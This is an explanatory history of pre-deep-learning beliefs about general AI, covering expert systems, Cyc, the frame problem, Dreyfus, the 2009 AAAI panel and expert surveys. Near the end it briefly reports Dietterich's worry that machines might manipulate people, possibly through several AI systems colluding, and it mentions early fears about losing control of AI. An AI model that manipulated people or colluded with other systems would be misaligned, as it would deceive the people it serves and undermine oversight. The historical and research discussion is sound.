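# What people believed about general intelligence before deep learning, and how it shaped early arguments about AI risk

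## What could AI do in the 2000s, and what did "narrow" and "general" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that take intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, reading handwriting or driving a car. For most of the field's history, a working AI program could do only one such task. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, changed this after about 2012, and by the 2020s a single model could write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

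The first arguments that AI might endanger humanity predate deep learning. The people who made them had seen machines that played chess or read bank cheques, and had to guess how anyone would get from those to a machine with general abilities. Sceptics guessed differently, as did many of the people who built the machines. Some of these guesses became premises in arguments about safety. If a guess about how people will build a machine is wrong, a warning that starts from it may also be wrong, or may still hold because it didn't depend on the guess.

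### The machines of the period

The oldest of the main approaches is symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), in which people write down facts and rules in a formal language and a program reasons over them. The General Problem Solver, an early example from the 1950s, took a goal, such as solving a puzzle, and split it into smaller and smaller subgoals until each could be handled by a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it learned nothing from solving them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits the category more loosely. Its programmers supplied the rules of chess and the standards for judging a position, but it worked by searching through possible moves very quickly and did little logical reasoning.

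Some of the first AI researchers had expected a computer chess champion to be capable of much more. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would hold the title within ten years. According to a 1983 history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, Simon's generation believed that whoever found the essence of great chess would have found the core of human intellectual behaviour. When Deep Blue won, forty years after Simon's forecast, it could only play chess.

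Expert systems were the commercial form of symbolic AI. Engineers questioned a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as a long list of if-then rules, which a program then chained together to reach a recommendation. The first big success was R1, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1988 the chemical firm DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. A firm that wanted help with a hundred jobs needed about a hundred systems. This narrowness was partly deliberate. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that the field turned during the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs, in part because building general systems had proved very hard.

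In statistical machine learning, the programmer chooses a mathematical model with adjustable settings, and a procedure tunes the settings on examples, so part of the program's rules come from data. One example is Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford team fitted with lasers, a camera and six computers. In October 2005 it won the Grand Challenge, a driverless race across the Mojave desert set up by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Stanley finished the 132-mile course in just under seven hours. Thrun recalls in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* that the best robot had covered 7.3 miles the year before.

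*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how learning improved the car's obstacle detection. Lasers on the roof measured the height of the ground ahead, and the software marked a patch as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set threshold. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its tilt could create false obstacles on a flat road. With the threshold at 15 centimetres, the software wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground in a test set as obstacles. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser readings, and built a statistical model of that drift. Then a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the ground the car drove over as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, and adjusted the model's settings one at a time to fit those labels better. On separate test data,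 the share of false obstacles fell to 0.002%.

That was a large gain from data that took little effort to collect, but it was limited to one job. The organisers gave each team the route in advance as a list of 2,935 points. When Stanley caught up with a rival, officials paused the rival so that Stanley only had to pass a stationary vehicle. Thrun and colleagues say that Stanley could not drive in traffic and that its software could not have told tall grass from rocks.

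A neural network is one kind of learning machine, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths (the "weights") are adjustable numbers. Training starts with an example whose right answer is known. The network produces an output, and a formula called a loss function measures its error. Back-propagation then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of examples.

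The best-known network of the period, LeNet-5, read handwriting. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) report that it formed the core of a commercial system that read millions of bank cheques a month (the abstract gives several million a day). They mainly argued that designers should rely more on learning and less on rules of thumb. In most recognisers then, engineers chose by hand which features of an image mattered, and only the last stage learned anything. They complained that this work "must be redone for each new problem". LeNet-5 learned its own features from raw pixels. But LeCun and colleagues had designed the network's layout for two-dimensional images, and they held that no learning technique could succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. Learning had reduced the handwork within a task, but nobody yet had a *learned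 generalist*, meaning one trained model that performs many kinds of task without being programmed for each.

### How "narrow AI" and "AGI" came into use

All of these systems were *narrow AI*, the usual name for a system that is competent at only one task or domain. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the phrase as the opposite of "strong AI". In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) applied it to programs for specific tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and driving, and said that it covered most AI work at the time. Their preface opens with a 2000 interview in which Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

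The word "general" took longer to settle on. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and his co-editor were looking for a book title around 2002. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Kurzweil's "strong AI" was also unsuitable. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", would needlessly insult the makers of systems like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a different idea, associated with John Searle, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also concedes that "general" is not quite accurate, since every real system will be better at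 some problems than at others.

Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before Legg, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. This is the earliest use Goertzel knows of. Gubrud meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud warned of a war machine that ran itself, "ordered into action without delay or resistance".

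In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin used AGI to mean, "loosely speaking", systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, can handle many sorts of hard problem in many settings, and can learn to deal with problems that were unknown to them when they were built. Their definition describes something closer to a mind than Gubrud's, which depends on whether the machine can replace a person at work. Their introduction even lists worries and feelings among the things an AGI would have. Both definitions require breadth and the ability to cope with the new, and this report uses AGI in that shared sense, to mean a system that can handle the wide range of problems that people can, including unfamiliar ones.

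While the book was in preparation, academic workshops began using a competing label, "Human-Level Intelligence", in their titles. Goertzel and Pennachin welcomed the interest but disliked the name. Many of the designs in their volume did not try to copy the brain, and human ability is strong at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what "level" a machine built very differently would have to reach. They suggested a better yardstick in the work of Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had described general intelligence in abstract mathematical terms. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that this work did not provide a practical design.

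The name also identified a small and unfashionable community. Both editors were building an AGI system called Novamente, and they wrote that colleagues treated such work almost like the search for a perpetual motion machine. They claimed no great success for any of the approaches in the book. The serious estimates they had heard from scientists who thought the goal possible ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

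### Three groups and four beliefs

Three groups of people matter for what follows. The builders of symbolic systems included John McCarthy; Allen Newell, whose program Soar grew out of a search for a single theory of human cognition; and Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, an attempt to write down all of common sense in logic. The sceptics included the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose critique Muehlhauser judges the most substantive of the field's early years. The early writers on AI risk included Gubrud and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1959 idea that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Later writers call this an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in capability as an AI improves its own ability to improve itself.

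The groups overlapped. Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2007 book appears among the AGI designs and is itself one. Part of it covers "seed AI", a simple first general AI built to improve its own design. Minsky had spent his career building AI but sounded like a sceptic in 2000.

People within each group also disagreed. Goertzel and Pennachin thought the knowledge in Cyc was only a small part of what a mind needs. Dreyfus doubted that programs following rules would ever behave intelligently, while Searle rejected the idea that behaving intelligently is enough for having a mind. Gubrud wrote about obedient armies, whereas Yudkowsky worried about what the machine itself would try to do.

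Four beliefs about how machines would become general run through these writings, though few people held all four.

The *brittleness belief* is that systems built from hand-written knowledge stay narrow. A system is brittle if it fails suddenly on cases its builders did not foresee. Anyone who had watched firms commission a separate expert system for each job had reason to expect more brittleness.

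According to the *architecture belief*, generality needs a special design or a deep insight, and more data and computing power will not produce it. Extra speed had made Deep Blue better at chess and at nothing else. McCarthy said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan from 1981 to build intelligent computers, failed, and Goertzel and Pennachin blamed its lack of a theory of mind. Good leaned the other way, at least in 1962. He thought that once somebody had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, getting to that of a baby would probably be a matter of spending many times as much.

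People who held the *written-goal belief* expected an AI's goal to be a separate part that its programmers specify, as it was in the programs they knew. The General Problem Solver started from a goal someone gave it, and Deep Blue's programmers decided what counted as a good position. Nobody wrote LeNet-5's weights by hand, but even there, training set the weights by reducing an error measure that the designers had chosen.

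The last belief, the *late-language belief*, is that machines will understand ordinary language only when they are close to general intelligence. An ordinary sentence can be about anything, so understanding it seems to require knowledge of nearly everything. Early results gave little reason to think otherwise. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

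## Why did hand-built systems fail outside their domain?

The builders of symbolic AI described its weaknesses in print while firms were still buying expert systems. John McCarthy, who had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense, gave one of the clearest accounts in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not recognise when a case fell outside it.

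### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked the doctor about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, then recommended antibiotics. The doctor could type only single words or stock phrases, so the program never had to process ordinary English. Each of its rules specified an action to carry out if a pattern matched the facts collected so far. Within its specialty, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease when they had to work in the same way.

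Some of MYCIN's failures were easy to spot. Scientists came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a doctor who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". The program's failure with cholera was more dangerous because it still recommended a treatment. If a doctor entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

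Tetracycline does attack the bacterium, but the recommendation is incomplete. To see why, a reasoner has to know that the infection has damaged the gut, that the patient keeps losing fluid while the drug works, and that people who lose too much fluid die. MYCIN could not represent most of this. Its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death.

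MYCIN also went straight from the facts to a recommendation, without working out what a treatment would do. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy noted that nobody could ask it what would happen to a patient who took penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. McCarthy added that cholera would have been difficult for richer systems too, because the formal languages he knew of described an event by the situation it left behind. They handled simultaneous events poorly, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient dehydrates.

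A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, and McCarthy did not think every program needed common sense. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, he told a questioner that the physician was supposed to supply it for MYCIN and that chess programs did without it. A brittle program could still be useful to someone who understood its limits. Brittleness caused trouble when people wanted a program to work alone, or on problems that nobody had defined in advance.

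### Why narrow systems worked at all

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), by Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, offers an explanation for why these programs succeeded despite lacking so much. It argues that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of a task, and that many useful tasks need little of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to make a program competent at such a task, and that the same number again took it much of the way to full expertise.

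They illustrated this with Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one chemical formula, 42,867,912 structures were geometrically possible. Accounting for the number of bonds each atom can form cut the total to 14.7 million. Rules of thumb about one kind of measurement, mass spectrometry, brought it down to 1.28 million, and basic chemistry reduced it to 1.07 million. Adding rules for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, left one structure. A faster computer could have searched the 43 million candidates more quickly, but a few conversations with chemists made that search unnecessary.

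The shortcuts that made these programs efficient also made them brittle. Specialists use shortcuts that suit their usual cases, and engineers copied them without the understanding behind them. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program that schedules machines on a factory floor, where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people could work out that the machine is still usable for large parts, though small ones might fall through the hole. A typical expert system could not, because its builders had described the machines at one fixed level of detail, which left out parts like the base plate.

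People also make mistakes at the edge of what they know, but they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look for a loose connection, or turn the circuit off and on again. A program for diagnosing skin disease had no such general knowledge, so if it was given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, it might conclude that the car had measles.

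Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the tempting idea of joining several hundred expert systems into a general one had not worked. Each system simplified matters such as time and belief to suit its own task, and the simplifications were incompatible. Joining the systems would require nearly all the knowledge that people assume everyone else has.

### Two bottlenecks

The purpose of Cyc was to put that knowledge into a machine. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd set out the plan in *CYC* (1985). They named two obstacles to building large intelligent programs: brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge by hand, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They used a single medical rule to show how the two were connected.

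Suppose an expert enters a rule that if the doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule works well until a patient lies and the program makes a wrong diagnosis. The engineer then adds an exception for things that people lie about. The program has no information about lying, so the engineer has to list those things, perhaps illegal drug use or a family history of insanity. The list will probably miss something, and it will go out of date as attitudes change. Every repair takes more labour and covers only the failure that prompted it.

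Lenat and colleagues called the underlying mistake a "knowledge illusion". The rule seems sensible to people because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. Lenat's group wrote that the program might as well have been given this rule: if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C).

They proposed tying the terms to general knowledge. In Cyc, asking a question would be a kind of communication, and the entry for communication would list the conditions for it to succeed. The program could then suppose that each condition fails, and so find exceptions without anyone having to think of them beforehand. For example, the patient might have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly.

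A large store of knowledge would also make it easier to add more. An engineer could enter "patients" by copying the entry for "students", since both are people who receive a service, and changing the details. The same store was therefore meant to relieve both bottlenecks, if somebody could build it.

### McCarthy on generality and the frame problem

McCarthy also wanted a shared store of common sense, but he doubted that anyone yet knew how to write it. He lectured on generality for his 1971 Turing Award, then found that he could not get his thoughts into publishable form. He tried again in 1986 in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* and judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever".

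McCarthy pointed to two symptoms of AI programs' lack of generality. A small addition to what a program did often meant rewriting it from the data structures up, and no one could make a general database of common sense that any program could consult. He thought the key problem was finding a language in which to express such knowledge.

His own candidate was mathematical logic, because a logical statement does not depend on how anyone will use it. For example, a person who knows that objects make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise or to avoid making one. Someone who hears brakes squeal but no crash can use it to infer that the cars missed each other. A rule in an expert system, by contrast, ties the fact to one procedure.

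Logic can also deal with things that nobody has listed. McCarthy's example was the definition of a sterile container as one that is sealed and holds no living bacteria. An expert system could apply this definition only to particular bacteria, one after another, so it could not work out that canning succeeds because heating a sealed tin kills everything inside at once.

But logic demanded a great many statements that people never need to make. McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty in 1969 and called it the *frame problem*: how to describe what an action changes without also having to list everything it leaves alone. Murray Shanahan gives a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A program has two rules:

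- After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would say the object is now blue, but the two rules don't imply this, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The program needs a further statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are called frame axioms.

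Most actions leave most things unchanged, so a system with M kinds of action and N kinds of property needs almost M × N statements about what actions do not change. With 200 actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), a draft abstract for a workshop, McCarthy called it unreasonable and even infeasible to write them all for a general database. He also thought it must be unnecessary, since people are not conscious of large numbers of such facts.

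The obvious solution is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Ordinary mathematical logic can't express such a rule, because in it a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. In everyday reasoning, though, you may decide to ask a friend who has a car for a lift, then change your mind on hearing that the car is at the garage. From the late 1970s McCarthy and others developed "nonmonotonic" logics, which allow conclusions to be revised in this way. The builders of a database could then state that birds fly unless something is abnormal, and later add exceptions for penguins, or for birds with their feet encased in concrete, without rewriting the original statement.

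The new logics produced some odd conclusions of their own, and fixing this took years. Shanahan now considers the technical frame problem more or less solved. Philosophers took up a broader version, which is still disputed. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard has to update its stored facts. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. A robot with human-level knowledge cannot check every fact it holds each time it lifts an arm. It should check only the relevant ones, but which facts are relevant depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in principle anything might be relevant.

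McCarthy had a similar problem when he wrote axioms. Each time he settled on some, he could think of a situation in which they failed. Even for "the book is on the table," one has to decide what may lie between the book and the table, or whether "on" means anything in a spacecraft. "There simply isn't a most general context," he concluded. He proposed labeling every statement with the context in which it holds, but admitted that the idea was still vague.

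### From EURISKO to Cyc

Doug Lenat came to the problem of common sense through his work on programs that learn. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Its results surprised him hundreds of times before it stalled. AM could invent concepts but not rules of thumb, so Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, that could invent both.

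EURISKO ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Its best-known success was a 1981 tournament for a game of space battles, which it won with a fleet of 96 ships, while a typical opponent had about 20 large ones. Lenat went through the program's results each morning and threw out the bad ideas, and he credited himself with 60% of the win.

Then EURISKO also stalled. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, and had hoped it would be the need for new ways to represent knowledge. He and Feigenbaum concluded instead that both programs had started with too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. In their view, people learn by relating new things to what they already know, so a program that knows little will soon stop learning.

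The evidence for this diagnosis was thin. A learning program may also stall because its learning method is poor, and Lenat and Feigenbaum offered little against that possibility beyond their judgement that the methods were "probably adequate". They went further and proposed the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated control mechanism that is still unknown. This is close to the opposite of the architecture belief. They were equally dismissive of hopes for a simple learning system, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain wishes.

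Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why he had ruled out reading as a starting point, though it would have been the quickest way to give a machine this knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". The grammar is the same either way, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrations to tell who is meant. (Sentence pairs of this kind later became a test for AI, the Winograd Schema Challenge.) Lenat reasoned that a machine could not learn common sense from text because it needed common sense to understand the text. This was an argument for the late-language belief. He saw no choice but to write the first million or so statements by hand, and he recalled starting in 1984 with little expectation of success.

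Lenat and Feigenbaum had three rough estimates of how many concepts a useful knowledge base would need, and all three came out near a million. One multiplied the 30,000 articles of a desk encyclopedia by 30 entries each. Another started from the 200,000 words in a Japanese dictionary project, with an entry for each word in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky supplied the third by assuming that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside the much larger figures from counting connections between brain cells, because it was unclear how the brain stores memories in them. From the estimate of a million, they forecast that building the knowledge base would take about a decade, $50 million and 200 person-years of work. After that, they expected the machine to learn mostly by reading, and finally by making its own discoveries.

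Lenat and colleagues began with encyclopedia articles, mainly to record the common-sense knowledge the articles left out. The first article they tried described coke, the fuel made from coal, in three sentences. To follow it, a reader must already know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people burn fuel to release energy, and that a factory's products are normally worth more than the materials that go into them. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

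### What Cyc achieved

By 1995, according to Lenat, the project had taken 100 person-years of work. Cyc contained about 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-written statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat. The number of statements reached a million roughly when the 1987 forecast had predicted, but that forecast was for concepts, each of which might have many statements. Lenat considered the exact totals unimportant.

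The team had also changed its methods. Cyc now assigned each statement to one or more contexts, much as McCarthy had suggested, because some statements are true only in certain contexts. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but during heart surgery the heart is visible. Prototype applications were running, including one that looked for impossible entries in company records, such as employees whose hiring date came before their birth. Lenat thought Cyc was close to being able to learn from text, and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

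Twenty-one years later, Cyc's developers were looking for customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and Cyc was meant to list suitable patients and explain each choice, an advantage over programs that cannot explain their output. But the developers first had to add new information to Cyc for the project, as the builders of an expert system would have done.

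*Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. That is ten times the labour and four times the money forecast in 1987, before adjusting for inflation. The rapid learning that was supposed to follow the hand-coding did not come, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent. The totals are Liu's reconstruction of a secretive company's history, but the outcome would be much the same if they were off by half.

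This is evidence against Lenat's plan, but it does not refute everyone who thought knowledge was what AI lacked. Cyc may have held the wrong kind of knowledge, or held it in a form that made learning difficult. Among people who later argued about AI risk, the economist Robin Hanson admired the project and Yudkowsky did not. In the 1980s, many of the researchers who wrote most candidly about brittleness thought they could cure it. They agreed that an expert system with a few hundred rules would stay narrow, but Lenat expected a system with a million to be different, and McCarthy hoped that a better logical language would make such a system possible. The first section's version of the brittleness belief is therefore stronger than what either of them held.

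### Common sense without a list of facts

After long careers in this tradition, Brachman and Levesque (2021) still thought common sense was what AI lacked. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, they wrote that they thought this lack also explained failures in systems trained on data, including the language model GPT-3 and the self-driving cars of the time. They considered these systems as prone to failure just outside their expertise as the expert systems of the 1980s.

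They no longer believed that more facts would be enough. By 2019 Cyc had millions of statements and over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, but they compared systems of its type to a calculator. A person chooses the question, supplies the relevant facts and presses a button, and the conclusion doesn't affect what the system does next. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge to achieve practical goals. People get through much of the day on routine and use common sense when something unexpected interrupts it. A machine would need to detect the interruption, recall relevant experience, and recognise when the problem needs slower thought rather than a quick answer.

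Brachman and Levesque had thus moved from Lenat's position towards the architecture belief, since they wanted a design that applies knowledge at the right moment. They did not claim to have one, and their paper is mostly a list of research questions. They wrote that machine learning had concentrated on classifiers and on "predictive technologies like transformers", the type of neural network behind GPT-3. One of their questions was what a learning machine would look like if it were built to learn the sort of general knowledge found in Cyc.

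## Why did sceptics conclude that dangerous AI was far off or impossible?

McCarthy and Lenat expected a better logic or a larger store of facts to fix brittleness. Sceptics saw the same failures and concluded that general AI was remote or impossible, and that it was too early to worry about losing control of it. Some argued that nobody can write human skill down as rules, so a machine that runs on rules will never have it. Others argued that researchers had been promising general AI since the 1950s but had produced narrow programs, so the safest forecast was more narrow programs.

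### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used both arguments in "Alchemy and AI", a combative paper he wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, later checked the paper's forecasts against what happened. Dreyfus had noticed a cycle in AI research, in which early successes led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment.

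Dreyfus's argument in principle started from how people do things they are good at. Recognising an object is largely unconscious, so people who can do it can't give an engineer a rule for it. Language poses a related problem, because many sentences are ambiguous and a listener relies on context to find the right meaning. A programmer can add a rule for using context, but the program then needs another rule for deciding which parts of the context matter, and so on. McCarthy, whose axioms kept failing in new situations, treated this as an unsolved problem in logic, while Dreyfus took it as a sign that people and computers work in very different ways.

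Armstrong and colleagues found much of this remarkably prescient for an outsider writing in the early days of computing, but thought Dreyfus took his conclusions too far. He wrote that computers might be near the boundary of their abilities, that "nothing directly" could then be done towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital machines could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues chose to rely on the 1965 text.

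The part of Dreyfus's argument about writing rules does not apply to trained neural networks. LeNet-5 was reading cheques in the 1990s, and no engineer had given it a rule for what a 7 looks like. If people recognise things without knowing how, that is a reason to train a machine on examples instead of interviewing experts. The digital computer running a network does follow exact instructions at every step, as a defender of Dreyfus could point out, but those instructions are for multiplying and adding numbers, and engineers can write them without knowing how people recognise a 7. To exclude networks, Dreyfus needed the stronger claim that no digital process can produce skill, whether people or training set its details.

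His remark about non-digital automata suggests that he believed this in 1965, and his claims were just as sweeping almost fifty years later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his reply to a questionnaire that the two philosophers sent out from November 2012. He refused to fill it in, saying that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". "All work" includes neural networks, which were one of the options on the form, so the difficulty of stating rules does not support such a broad verdict.

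The problem of relevance is harder to set aside, because a network trained on cheques learned nothing about what mattered in other tasks. J. Mark Bishop, who did answer the questionnaire, cited Dreyfus and Searle on this problem. In his remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, he argues that a general system is very unlikely to be a simple sum of narrow ones. He joked that a good AI researcher is proficient at programming but also knows all about Tolkien and enjoys heavy metal, and that these areas may not be independent. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said much the same of expert systems, but Bishop went further and said he could not seriously envisage an algorithm with the overall understanding required. This last claim is weaker evidence, because it depends on what one person could imagine.

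### The argument from the record

Most researchers who doubted that general AI was near did not need a theory of skill. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the failed forecasts of the field's founders. When money and excitement returned in the 1980s, people hoped for useful expert systems. Reputation may also have played a part. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". That gave researchers a motive to avoid talk of thinking machines, whatever the evidence.

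At first, computer scientists disagreed about whether AI would be dangerous, even though many thought human-level machines were far off. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 42% expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Michie also asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

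### The AAAI panel

The best-known statement of the sceptical view came from the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Several were leading machine learning researchers who knew what learning machines could do, including Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the self-driving car Stanley. None of the early writers on AI risk was on the panel.

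The panel's members split into three groups, on the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The report records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" (Kurzweil's name for a radical transformation driven by technology) and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

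The group on pace and control wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But the interim report contains very little of that rationale. Horvitz and Selman gave no dates, and no argument that a machine could not improve its own design. They came closest with a brief version of the argument from the record, which compared AI with biology in 1975. The biologists had faced fast-moving developments and had recently halted some of their own experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its own scientists found somewhat disappointing.

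The panel was less dismissive than "overall skepticism" may suggest. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. Members generally supported research on verifying what complex systems might do. They doubted that machines would escape human control, but they took other dangers seriously. The group on shorter-term problems worried that criminals or hostile governments would misuse AI, for example in malware that studies its victims and then acts in secret.

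Dietterich gave his own reasons a few years later, in a comment on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He did not see why anyone would want to build a machine with broad freedom to act when people could use its conclusions and make the decisions themselves. The main danger he saw was that such machines might manipulate people, but he doubted this would happen because he thought it would require several systems with different owners to collude. His argument about incentives could hold even if general AI were close.

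Selman's view of the field's progress later changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalled that its members saw no great urgency and that warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed alarmist. Since then, he wrote, many AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed someone would supply a description of the machine's surroundings. Even Stanley, in Selman's words, had driven "blind". Once machines could perceive their surroundings, that earlier work became more useful.

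Selman also pointed to deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He noted that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had moved away from neural networks. Although he had revised his view of the pace of AI, he still listed common sense as an unknown, and illustrated it with a sentence much like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators.

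Sceptics who argued from AI's track record deserve credit for changing their minds when that record changed, but they could not have predicted the change from their argument.

### What researchers said when asked

The panel included only part of the field. Several surveys from these years covered a wider range of people, and their results depend heavily on who responded and what the questions were about.

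At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the audience voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 votes were for more than 50 years and another 41% were for never. This vote is the strongest support for the sceptics in any of the surveys. But the target was so demanding that someone who expected machines to do nearly every job could still have answered "never" because of some human trait that no job requires.

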